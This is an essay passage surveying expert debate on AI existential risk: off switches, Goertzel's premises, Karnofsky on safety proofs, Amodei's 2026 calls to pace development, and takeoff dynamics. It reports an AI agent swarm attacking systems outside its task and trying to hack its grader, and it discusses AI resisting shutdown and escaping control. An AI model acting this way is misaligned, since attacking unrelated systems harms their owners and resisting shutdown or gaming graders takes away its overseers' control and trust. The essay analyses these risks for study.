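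### Off switches, tests and street lamps

Many respondents expected ordinary engineering to keep AI safe. Uther accepted that AI systems had already malfunctioned and killed people, and guessed that the discovery of fire had probably killed someone too, and perhaps most of a village. But he thought an off switch would be easy to build in, and expected everyone else to destroy any system that tried to exterminate humanity. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book about giving machines a conscience, thought standard testing and quality assurance would be enough. Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University, saw "every prospect" of building an AI that behaved reasonably, if anyone could build an AI at all.

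Yudkowsky had already argued that a weak AI with a bad goal would pass its tests and that a strong one would anticipate being switched off. Anderson came closest to answering him. She argued that all intelligent systems make mistakes, so people could always unplug the newest AI "sooner or later". She said this would take ten people armed with pitchforks and ten copies of last year's best model. This answers Yudkowsky's argument as long as last year's model is nearly as good as this year's and helps the humans. Yudkowsky had accepted something similar as a fallback if there was no jump in capability.

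A discussion among readers of the interviews produced a more detailed version of the engineers' case. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal is to keep the light on a street corner constant, and which comes to resent the sun for rising and setting. An engineer replied that nobody would specify a lamp that way. A sensible designer would accept any brightness within a broad band, count only the next five years, and charge the system for what it used:

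U = F(light at the detector) − G(resources used)

Suppose five years of good light are worth 1,000 points, and the lamp already has a 99.9% chance of providing them. A scheme that raises the chance to 99.99% adds 0.0009 × 1,000, or 0.9 points. The lamp will reject the scheme if carrying it out would subtract more than that, and conquering the solar system would subtract far more. The engineer admitted that the lamp would still resist being taken down early, and that even a very well designed maximiser without such limits would be unacceptably dangerous.

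The lamp example shows that a limited goal can remove most of the reason for extreme behaviour, but only if *G* penalises the loss of everything people would mind losing. If the designer counts electricity but forgets the neighbours' gardens, *G* includes no penalty for destroying them. The proposal also depends on the people building powerful AI wanting systems with limited goals like the lamp's, when a company might prefer a machine that makes as much money as possible.

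Respondents were especially scornful of the demand for proof that an AI would be safe. Pei Wang, who was trying to build an AGI, asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had had to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. Hall compared it to demanding proof from a baby's DNA that the child would never sin. Littman pointed out that humans are not provably friendly to one another even after thousands of years of practice at negotiating. These are fair criticisms of Yudkowsky's hope for formal proof, but they don't make AI any safer, and if nobody can prove that a very powerful AI is harmless, that is at least as good a reason for caution as for giving up the attempt. Loveland thought the attempt was important even though he expected it to fail. Korb, though confident, called the risks the key issue in the ethics of AI and said that without a good case the research might have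 to stop.

### Who was making the argument

Some researchers commented on the people making the arguments. Hayes blamed Kurzweil and other writers for "somewhat uninformed fantasies", and dismissed general AI as a field that had achieved nothing. He strongly suspected that the field existed only because its members were frustrated that real experts did not believe their more hysterical predictions. Gacs had glanced at LessWrong and supposed that Kurzweil's books, which he had not read, had influenced the questions. The anonymous expert who was waiting for a new Newton thought the whole subject was best left to science-fiction writers.

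LessWrong readers treated the experts in much the same way. One argued that ordinary AI and general AI were different fields despite their similar names, so expertise in the first counted for little in the second. Another suggested that researchers might be dismissive because they had never come across AIXI and similar theories. When Kruel put this to Hayes, Hayes replied that he knew that work and did not consider it directly relevant to practical AI. One reader noted that Ernest Rutherford had split the atom without believing in atomic power. Another countered that Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had been too optimistic in hoping to derive all of mathematics from a fixed set of axioms.

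Nobody was an expert on machines smarter than people, because none existed. Predicting what such a machine would do with a badly chosen goal requires understanding decisions and incentives as much as programming. Credentials still count for something when there are no data, and in 2011 someone new to the subject had good reason to trust Hayes over an unknown blogger. But Hayes's remarks about fantasies, true or not, had no bearing on whether the argument was sound.

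### Machines as successors

Loveland, whose 95% looks like the most alarming number Kruel received, expected artificial minds to replace humans as part of a natural sequence and did not offer the figure as a warning. He hoped humanity would be lucky enough to survive until it could "evolve into, or be taken over by, another type of intelligence". Dyer thought every civilisation that avoids destroying itself will eventually build artificial beings, because biological ones are too well adapted to their home planets to cross space.

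The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder reacted similarly when Tallinn spoke at a conference on the foundations of physics in Copenhagen in August 2011. In *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), written the next day, she admitted that she knew little about the topic. She thought AI was much further off than Tallinn did, because the hard part would be building something that runs as reliably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. She also did not see why she should mind if a more intelligent species took over, provided nobody suffered in the transition. She hoped it would preserve elements of human culture, and thought an intelligent species would. She believed people destroy life out of negligence or stupidity, so the best protection was to make the machines "really intelligent".

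One of her readers suspected Tallinn of projecting human aggression onto machines. Another was more afraid of heavily armed steel robots as clever as ants, which he expected within ten years, than of robots as clever as humans. A third explained the paperclip maximiser and added that a cockroach is, in a sense, a cockroach maximiser, which is no less absurd but exists.

Hossenfelder replied that even a machine only as intelligent as a cockroach would try to improve paperclip makers rather than paperclips. That would restart evolution, and the machine would discover that variety makes a system more resilient. Since the Earth's resources are finite, it would need a science programme to reach other planets, and culture would develop as a by-product. Kruel answered that the machine would improve itself only until further improvement was no longer worthwhile, and then make paperclips. He thought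 human science needs a variety of people largely because each person is biased.

Hossenfelder may be right that variety is useful, but an AI could get variety from different kinds of machines without keeping people. Her indifference to being replaced is harder to rebut because it rests on a value. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would have agreed that a future full of worthwhile minds need not be human. They disputed that such minds would appear on their own, since an AI could instead fill the universe with paperclips and leave no culture for anyone to inherit.

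### Michael Littman, 2011 to 2025

Littman restated his view over many years. When he answered Kruel, he gave a human-level machine only a 1% chance of becoming vastly superhuman within five years. Among the dangers from science, he most feared high-energy physics experiments, then biological agents. He feared AI much less than either.

In July 2017, a blogger who was trying to assess the risk from superintelligence asked Michael Littman, by then a professor at Brown University, to explain his position. According to *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he thought people would probably build machines as clever as humans eventually, but only after many conceptual breakthroughs. He did not believe neural networks and reinforcement learning could get there without new ideas. Working with them had made him less impressed, because the results he tried to reproduce often depended on getting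 a whole set of parameters just right.

Littman also criticised how people worked on AI risk. He said their deductions were consistent with one another, but nobody was testing them against the world, so nobody could tell whether they were making progress. In a follow-up email he added that physicists can extrapolate from small amounts of energy or gravity to large ones, but that it is a mistake to treat intelligence as that kind of physical quantity. Hayes had made the same objection, but Littman explained better why it matters. When the blogger asked what he would worry about if existing techniques did turn out to be enough, Littman found it hard to imagine, but doubted that loss of control would be among the most urgent problems.

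In September 2025 Michael Littman had just become Brown's first associate provost for AI, after running the division of the US National Science Foundation that covers intelligent systems. Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025) summarises a podcast in which he said that people are in charge: "Programs are not in charge, they're programs." He said AI was software, not magic or an evil spirit.

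Littman's conclusion stayed the same, but his technical reason for calm is weaker than it was, because neural networks and reinforcement learning have gone much further than he expected in 2017. His complaint about untested deductions was a good one then, but researchers can now run experiments on capable systems. The remark that programs are not in charge is true in law and in the workplace, but Yudkowsky's argument concerned a program that people could no longer overrule, and anyone who applies the remark to that case assumes people will keep control. Littman has spent much of his career making it easier for people to tell machines what they want. In 2017 he called getting better at specifying what people care about a great research problem, because the results would be useful straight away.

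## Critics who expected powerful AI but doubted the conclusion

Ben Goertzel was trying to build general AI, so he could not dismiss it as a fantasy, as Hayes had done. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and his company jointly paid for the start of OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. He held the title of Director of Research at the Institute for a while, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. He was still an adviser in 2010, when people influenced by the Institute filled the comments on his blog, saying they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody. One told him that anyone who built an AGI without being 100% sure it was safe was committing the Holocaust.

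Goertzel replied in October 2010 with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an essay available on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The "Scary Idea" was the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without first proving, or nearly proving, that the design is safe is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI could too. He was much more worried about nasty people using an early AGI for mass destruction.

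### Goertzel's four premises

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values might quickly turn into something with little or no respect for them.
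3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

He thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he found only the first reasonably plausible. Even there, he could imagine that great intelligence brings a sense of connection with the universe that would make a mind reluctant to crush others. He was no surer of this than of the opposite. When a LessWrong reader argued that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, another pointed to human psychopaths, who seem to do all right even though everyone else tries to detect them. A third asked the first reader how much empathy they had for an *E. coli* bacterium.

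Goertzel made a better objection to the first premise in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director. He recalled Anna Salamon telling a class at Rutgers University in 2010 that a superhuman AGI built without a theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When Goertzel asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random has effectively no chance of being friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like design, then raise it in a caring way among people.

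That answers the first premise as an argument against Goertzel's project, but his alternative depends on the AGI responding to a caring upbringing. A LessWrong reader had already pointed out that what you can teach a mind depends on the kind of mind it is. Tigers sometimes bite off their handlers' arms, even after years of care. Even children, who are born wanting approval, often ignore what their parents teach them about sex before marriage. Goertzel would have to build a mind that learns kindness from kind treatment, and the Institute objected that nobody knew how to do that.

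Goertzel disputed the second premise, arguing that human value is fairly robust. He said it has changed over time, already takes several forms and will probably keep changing alongside AGI. But all those forms are human, so they don't show what would happen if a programmer left out part of human value. One reader thought Goertzel had misstated the worry, which was mainly that programmers would underestimate how hard it is to put roughly human values into a machine at all, and less that those values would drift.

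Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. On the fourth premise, he had no strong sense of how a takeoff would turn out if it began with an AGI that seemed friendly but wasn't provably so. He expected experiments with early systems to show which features mattered. But near the end of the essay, he admitted a real risk that nasty people would take an early AGI and hastily create a superhuman one that did bad things "of its own volition". A reader asked whether this really differed from the Scary Idea. The mechanism is the same, except that Goertzel attributed the carelessness to different people.

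In 2012 Goertzel also argued that some goals are stupid in themselves, such as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser answered that this goal is stupid only when judged by other goals, such as Goertzel's own, and that a machine whose utility function rewarded it would be unlikely to change the goal. Goertzel then questioned whether a highly intelligent machine could stay devoted to such a goal. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so he expected real minds to run partly on other processes and to drift away from goals like this. He called the goal "out of sync with the Cosmos", and some readers respected him less for it. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument, but pointed out that the Institute, which paid people to think about such things, had none showing that such a machine was possible. Muehlhauser dropped the subject without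 replying.

One reader suggested that the two sides were picturing different machines. The Institute's supporters imagined a program like AIXI, while Goertzel imagined something roughly half program and half person, and neither side had a working example.

### "Could" and "almost sure"

Goertzel was most annoyed that the claim weakened when he challenged it. After he objected to the random-mind argument, Salamon said only that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel said he had had much the same argument with Yudkowsky and several others over the years. He asked the Institute to publicly repudiate the Scary Idea, give a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition.

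Muehlhauser publicly acknowledged that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to try to formalise the arguments, then write up clear ones for whatever he still believed. He also wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written, ten years earlier, something like the careful paper on the singularity that the philosopher David Chalmers had since written. In their own paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value". Goertzel thought this claim almost obvious, and far milder than what the Institute's people told him in conversation.

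Some readers could not see what Goertzel's reconstruction of the argument left out. One said it matched what they had been reading on LessWrong all along. Another replied that if nobody could refute Goertzel by posting a single link, the Institute should make writing the argument down a high priority.

In Goertzel's version, catastrophe requires a hard takeoff (premise 3) and then a bad outcome (premise 4), so the two probabilities multiply. Being "almost sure" of catastrophe, say 90%, would require about 95% for each. If each is 50%, the result is 25%, and if each is 10%, it is 1%. Nobody at the Institute had given evidence for anything like 95%, so Goertzel was right to reject "almost sure". But he had also declined to estimate either probability, and if he couldn't choose between 10% and 50% for each, he couldn't rule out a 25% chance of catastrophe.

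Goertzel wrote that showing that something scary is possible "is a very different thing from having an argument ...". This is true, but people take precautions against plenty of unlikely things. One LessWrong reader pointed out that 1% chances come up quite often. Another said that having no evidence of an approaching killer asteroid is no reason to stop looking for one. Neither reader relied on the argument that any chance, however tiny, justifies a donation when the stakes are this high. Holden Karnofsky rejected that argument and noted that prominent people at the Institute seemed to reject it too.

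Goertzel answered "better safe than sorry" by arguing that delay also kills people. He thought advanced AGI would surely help cure diseases, so avoiding it because of speculative worries meant "you're killing my grandma". The two risks can be compared by expected deaths. Around 2010, more than 50 million people died each year, out of a world population of about 7 billion. One per cent of 7 billion is 70 million, so if a year's delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save more lives on average than it lost, even if AGI could have prevented every death that year.

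Goertzel's case for going ahead with AGI depends more on his belief that delay would achieve very little than on catastrophe being unlikely. He thought delay would do little because people would learn how to make AGI safe mainly by building early versions and studying them, while the Institute hoped to learn it from theory.

### Could anyone prove an AI safe?

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. He argued that a mathematical proof describes an ideal computer, while a real one depends on the laws of physics, which physicists sometimes revise. He added that no proof could rule out aliens waiting to eat humanity once it reached an IQ of 333. He also suspected that any AGI able to run on a realistic amount of computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goal while rewriting itself, but it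 needed far too much computing power to be practical.

Goertzel's points about aliens and changing laws of physics would apply equally to any claim that a bridge is safe, and people still build bridges. His other objection is more serious. A proof has to show that the machine will pursue some exact goal, and nobody knows how to turn "safety" or "friendliness" into one, because people understand their own values largely through experience and empathy. The formal proofs that engineers use to check chips had given Yudkowsky hope, but those proofs rely on an exact statement of what it means to multiply two numbers correctly, and there is no such statement of what is good for people.

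In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky was even more pessimistic about proofs of safety. He imagined that the Institute had built a vastly superhuman AGI with a utility function it believed to be friendly, based on a formal argument that it considered airtight and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. He thought that switching the AGI on would still have a more than 90% chance of leading to a disaster as bad as if it had been unfriendly.

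Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who had compared the problem to cryptography. After decades of research, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to use the wrong definition of "secure". Karnofsky thought the comparison understated the danger, because the programmers might formalise their values correctly and find that the values themselves were catastrophic. Or the machine might have a mistaken picture of the world, and nobody would notice until the machine had already changed a great deal.

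Four things then have to be right: the values, the definition, the proof and the machine's picture of the world. If each independently has a 50% chance of being right, the project fails about 94% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, it fails about 34% of the time. Karnofsky's figure is reasonable only if experts are very unreliable at this kind of work, and he thought they would be, because they would have had no chance to practise. He wrote that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", and switching the machine on would risk the world on a complicated theory that nobody had tested.

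Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that the Institute had an all-powerful machine, and his 90% forecast applies only to that case. He also relied on the Institute's own view that even a small error would probably be fatal. He didn't think anyone had to build such a machine, since he believed an AI that only displayed its suggestions would be safer.

Muehlhauser had read a draft and told Karnofsky that he generally agreed with the complaints, which he considered either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". In his full reply, he welcomed Karnofsky's pessimism and added further reasons for it. An AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic picture of the world. Perhaps no team would be clever enough to succeed, or unselfish enough to turn down an AI that made its members kings of the universe. The idea of friendly AI might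 also be incoherent, because human brains show that general intelligence is possible, but nothing yet shows that a machine can stably pursue one set of preferences. Muehlhauser argued that if Karnofsky's alternative design failed, Karnofsky's first objection amounted to saying that research on friendliness could reduce the risk but not eliminate it, which the Institute had always said.

Karnofsky didn't accept this. He thought many people already believed that AGI might be dangerous. He also thought the Institute was promoting a particular way of building it that was riskier than ordinary software development, and that there might be safer ways nobody had thought of yet. Muehlhauser answered that a self-improving maximiser was only one of the approaches the Institute was considering, and that working out which was best required the kind of experts it wanted to hire. This plan was more modest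 than the one Karnofsky had attacked, and he replied that an organisation with such a broad mission had to be more impressive to deserve donations.

LessWrong readers had already discussed options between a complete proof and no precautions. One thought that a full proof was out of reach and would be as likely to contain bugs as the program itself, but that researchers should still move in that direction because they were publishing everything and taking no precautions. Another observed that a program will crash or loop forever unless somebody prevents it, yet companies ship software that works. The reply was that companies ship bugs in whatever they have not tested, which in a self-improving AGI would include the "not killing us all" parts. Karnofsky had used the need for testing as an argument against the Institute's plan, but it is an equally strong argument against switching on a very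 powerful machine without a plan.

### Dario Amodei in 2011 and 2026

Dario Amodei, who started out as a biologist and joined the field of AI in 2014, made a different objection on the 2011 call with Tallinn. When he said there might be no bomb, or a different one, he was questioning whether anyone had described the danger correctly. In the transcript by Karnofsky and Tallinn, he calls the framework of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that the concepts most likely "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". He also thought a company like Google or Facebook might soon come up with ideas that changed everyone's view of intelligent systems.

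Karnofsky preferred to suppose that there was a bomb, that nobody present knew anything about bombs, and that a bomb squad might be on its way. In that case, the ideas of the people present would not help the squad, and they should spend their time on something else. Tallinn replied that the burden of proof was on anyone who said the Institute's work could not be useful.

Amodei now runs Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most capable AI models, and he still distrusts arguments of this kind. In a January 2026 essay, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and criticises in his post *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that people who think AI will inevitably seek power have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. But in the same essay he called the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability "a recipe for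 existential danger". He now thinks that the danger may well be real, and that the Institute described it inaccurately.

Mowshowitz complained that Amodei was attacking a position his critics did not hold, since AI could destroy humanity even if power-seeking were not inevitable. He also quoted Harlan Stewart, another critic, who accused the AI industry of reversing the burden of proof. Stewart thought a company should have to show that its project will not destroy the world, instead of waiting for definitive proof that it will. A danger being possible doesn't make it likely, which is a good reason to doubt a confident prediction of doom, but it doesn't entitle anyone to go ahead with a project that might be dangerous.

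By September 2026, Amodei was no longer waiting for proof, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he called for companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm with no worse aims could have caused a catastrophe.

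In November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He wrote that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", though never zero. He considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

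Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it then had. Alignment means getting an AI to behave in line with human values and intentions. He also wants to block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

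Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that the risk can be made very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but sees no reason to assume good management will be enough for a superintelligence. He adds that Amodei has to believe it will be, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting an example of caution. Amodei also has an obvious financial interest, since Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. His concern is probably sincere, since the delay cost the company something, but that doesn't make his claim of "very small" risk any better supported than the "almost sure" claim was in 2010.

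### Learning from early systems

Goertzel's alternative to proof had four steps. Researchers would build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, and robot maids and butlers. They would study both the ethical behavior and the thinking of these systems. They would then use theory and experiment to reach a solid understanding of AGI and its ethics. Finally, humanity would decide collectively whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone.

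The first two steps are now normal practice and have produced knowledge that nobody had in 2010. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The early systems have not killed everyone, which is what Goertzel's angriest commenters feared his would do. The swarm was a failure that people survived and could study, the kind of feedback Karnofsky had said was missing. It is also evidence, at least for models like these, against the worry that an AI with bad aims would show no sign of them until it was too strong to stop.

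But useful feedback came late. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In September 2026 he feared that a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about both, people have only a few years between the first systems worth studying and the first that could do enormous damage, whereas Goertzel had expected to learn over "years & decades". Stewart, who doubts trial and error, does not see how a company can expect superhuman AI within years and also count on having time to correct its mistakes.

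The third step is unfinished. If researchers had a solid theory of how to make AI behave well, Anthropic would not have needed to delay a model to improve its alignment. Amodei believes another year or two of work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, which suggests he thinks the method works but needs more time than competition allows.

Nobody has taken the fourth step. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and each decides for itself when to train its next model. Amodei wants democratic governments to help companies coordinate and then to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Goertzel included a pause among humanity's choices in his plan, but he wrote in the same essay that people would not voluntarily halt technological progress.

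## Would AI improve itself suddenly?

Goertzel's plan to learn from early AI systems works only if a hard takeoff does not come first. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was probable. The AAAI's panel and several people who had followed the idea for years were sceptical.

Yudkowsky tried to explain why the intelligence explosion that Good had described in 1965 might be abrupt. People learn, and one discovery often makes the next one easier, but nobody has rewritten the human brain, which has changed little in ten thousand years. Evolution improved animals without improving itself much. Sexual reproduction sped evolution up but left it dependent on random mutations. An AI, he argued, could rewrite the part of itself that does the rewriting. If it became a better programmer, it could write a better version of itself, which would be a better programmer still.

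### Fermi's pile

People who doubted that AI would improve itself suddenly often pointed out how slowly AI research had moved. Yudkowsky answered with an example from physics in which steady work led to a sudden change. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago, layer by layer. A splitting atom releases neutrons, which may split other atoms, and the reaction can sustain itself once *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, reaches 1. Fermi calculated that this would happen between the 56th and 57th layers. The team finished layer 57 on 1 December 1942, with cadmium rods in place to absorb neutrons. The next afternoon they pulled the last rod out by another foot, and the reaction became self-sustaining.

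The difference between a dead pile and a live one was tiny. Suppose each improvement that an AI makes to itself leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average. One improvement then yields, counting itself,

1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

improvements in all, and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.0006, the total grows without limit.

Growth without limit can still be slow. When *k* is 1.0006, the number of improvements per round takes about 1,155 rounds to double. If a round lasts a thousandth of a second, doubling takes a little over a second. If a round lasts a month, because somebody has to train and test a new model each time, doubling takes 96 years. The value of *k* determines whether the process runs away, but whether anyone has time to react also depends on the length of a round.

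Yudkowsky assumed that each round of self-improvement would be short. He wrote that judging the speed of an AI by the speed of AI research was like judging the speed of a nuclear reaction by the speed of physics research, since transistors, like neutrons, act far faster than people do. This is a good answer to the claim that slow research rules out a sudden result. But it doesn't show that AI has a threshold like that of a nuclear pile, or that an AI could finish a round of self-improvement at anything like the speed of its transistors.

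He also described jumps that need no self-improvement. Evolution put fairly steady pressure on our ancestors for millions of years, yet they went from caves to skyscrapers in a few tens of thousands of years. An AI project might also jump ahead if a promising demonstration brought in $100 million, enough to buy a thousand times as much computing power. Yudkowsky doubted that this would produce a thousand times as much intelligence, but he noted that a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

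### What the returns decide

A short equation captures most of the disagreement. Let *I* be an AI's ability and *t* the time:

dI/dt = cIʳ

The left side is how fast ability grows, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *r* describes the returns, meaning how much faster research goes when the machine doing it gets better. It is 1 if doubling the machine's ability doubles the speed of research, below 1 if the speed less than doubles, and above 1 if it more than doubles.

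Suppose the machine starts with an ability of 1, and that *c* is 1 when time is in years. It reaches the following levels after this many months:

| Returns | Ability 2 | Ability 4 | Ability 8 | Ability 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = ½ | 10 | 24 | 44 | 72 |
| r = 1 | 8 | 17 | 25 | 33 |
| r = 2 | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.25 |

With *r* = ½ the machine never stops improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With *r* = 1 every doubling takes about eight months, which is exponential growth. With *r* = 2 each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the solution, I = 1/(1 − t), becomes infinite after one year.

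Nobody expects infinite ability. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), treats the infinity as a sign that something missing from the model, such as a physical limit, must take over before that date. He also explains where *r* might come from, using a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Two things hold research back in Jones's theory. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so that doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2 to the power λ, where λ is at most 1. And the easy ideas go first, an effect whose strength is β. If AI does the research, and more efficient AI means that the same computers can run more AI researchers, then

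r = 1 + λ − β

With λ at 0.6, a β of 0.4 gives *r* = 1.2 and an explosion, while a β of 0.8 gives *r* = 0.8 and a slowdown. The common objection that each design step is harder than the last means that β is above zero. This is surely true, but the objection succeeds only if β is larger than λ.

Ord argues that such models leave out the length of a round, which he calls the generation time. If building each new AI takes at least three months, ability cannot become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are. But ability could still grow very quickly. If four three-month rounds multiplied it by 2, 4, 8 and 16, the machine would be 1,024 times as able after a year.

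Yudkowsky had a similar equation in mind. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he described recursion as replacing y = F(t), where progress depends only on time, with dy/dt = F(y), where the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. He gave the example of a man who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. If the man spends the payments, he still has $10,000 after fifty years. If he reinvests them at the same rate, he has about $115,000. Yudkowsky accepted that most AIs would not take off. A compiler, which turns code into instructions a machine can run, can be used to optimise itself, but the gains soon run out.

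Yudkowsky argued, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, that a process that improves other processes should either "flatline, or FOOM" when turned on itself, and that progress at a human pace is extremely unlikely. A reader replied that this is convincing only if nothing in the process slows the improvement. Yudkowsky asked for an example other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out.

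The equation supports Yudkowsky's argument less than he needed. With *r* = 0.9 and the same starting point as in the table, the first doubling takes about nine months and the tenth about sixteen. With *r* = 1.1, the first takes about eight months and the tenth about four. In both cases, ability has grown a thousandfold after ten doublings, at a pace that people could follow. Yudkowsky was right about the very long run, but a fairly wide range of returns produces years of growth that is neither flat nor explosive. By 2013, Yudkowsky himself was calling the size of these returns an open problem.

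### Hanson's imaginary company

Hanson doubted that one project could get so far ahead of everyone else that the world would depend on its goals, though he did not deny that machines might become superintelligent. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

Hanson began by asking readers to imagine a venture capitalist with a business plan from a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. The company plans to keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Bursts of mutual improvement are common but usually end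 quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the power of computers years before most people did, but his team's tools did not make it radically productive, even at making tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have helped, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which build up in a large community of makers and users.

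Yudkowsky asked why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's project did not. His answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson was not sure he understood this. He objected that if recursion means the growth equation has a certain form, Engelbart's project either had it or did not, so it makes no sense to say that Engelbart was not recursive enough.

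Yudkowsky could have answered more simply that Engelbart's tools did only a small part of the work of inventing tools, because people still had to think of them. A tool that does half of a job instantly makes the whole job only twice as fast, while one that does 99% of it instantly makes the job a hundred times as fast. Hanson's example is therefore good evidence about tools that help people, but weaker evidence about a machine that could replace them. It also suggests tracking how much of the work of AI research AI can do.

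Hanson listed the factors that determine how far ahead the best competitor gets. The lead is larger when success depends on a few crucial choices and early winners can use their gains to win again, and smaller when competitors can copy one another and need each other's products. Early life seems to have eliminated every rival form, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added to it.

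Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again before an audience in June 2011. Hanson argued, in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, that one team was quite unlikely to find a new design so powerful that it could go "from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks". His view still allows AI to transform the economy quickly, as long as many firms share in it. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2013), agreed that superintelligence would come gradually if it came, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all.

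### Specialists, simulations and experiments

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had designed a forerunner of Bitcoin, accepted in 2011 that computers help improve computers and that this could temporarily produce faster-than-exponential growth. But he denied that this would amount to a runaway general intelligence, and he expected every such curve to flatten into an S-shape as it approached physical limits. One reader replied that the limits were so remote that computing power could still double many times. This seems right, since we can't infer how far growth will go just from knowing that it must eventually slow.

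Szabo had two more specific arguments. The first was that a general intelligence would lose badly in the marketplace to specialised machines, because the modern economy depends on extreme specialisation. This has turned out to be largely wrong. Specialised programs still play the best chess, but companies now use the same general models to write software, prove theorems and draft contracts.

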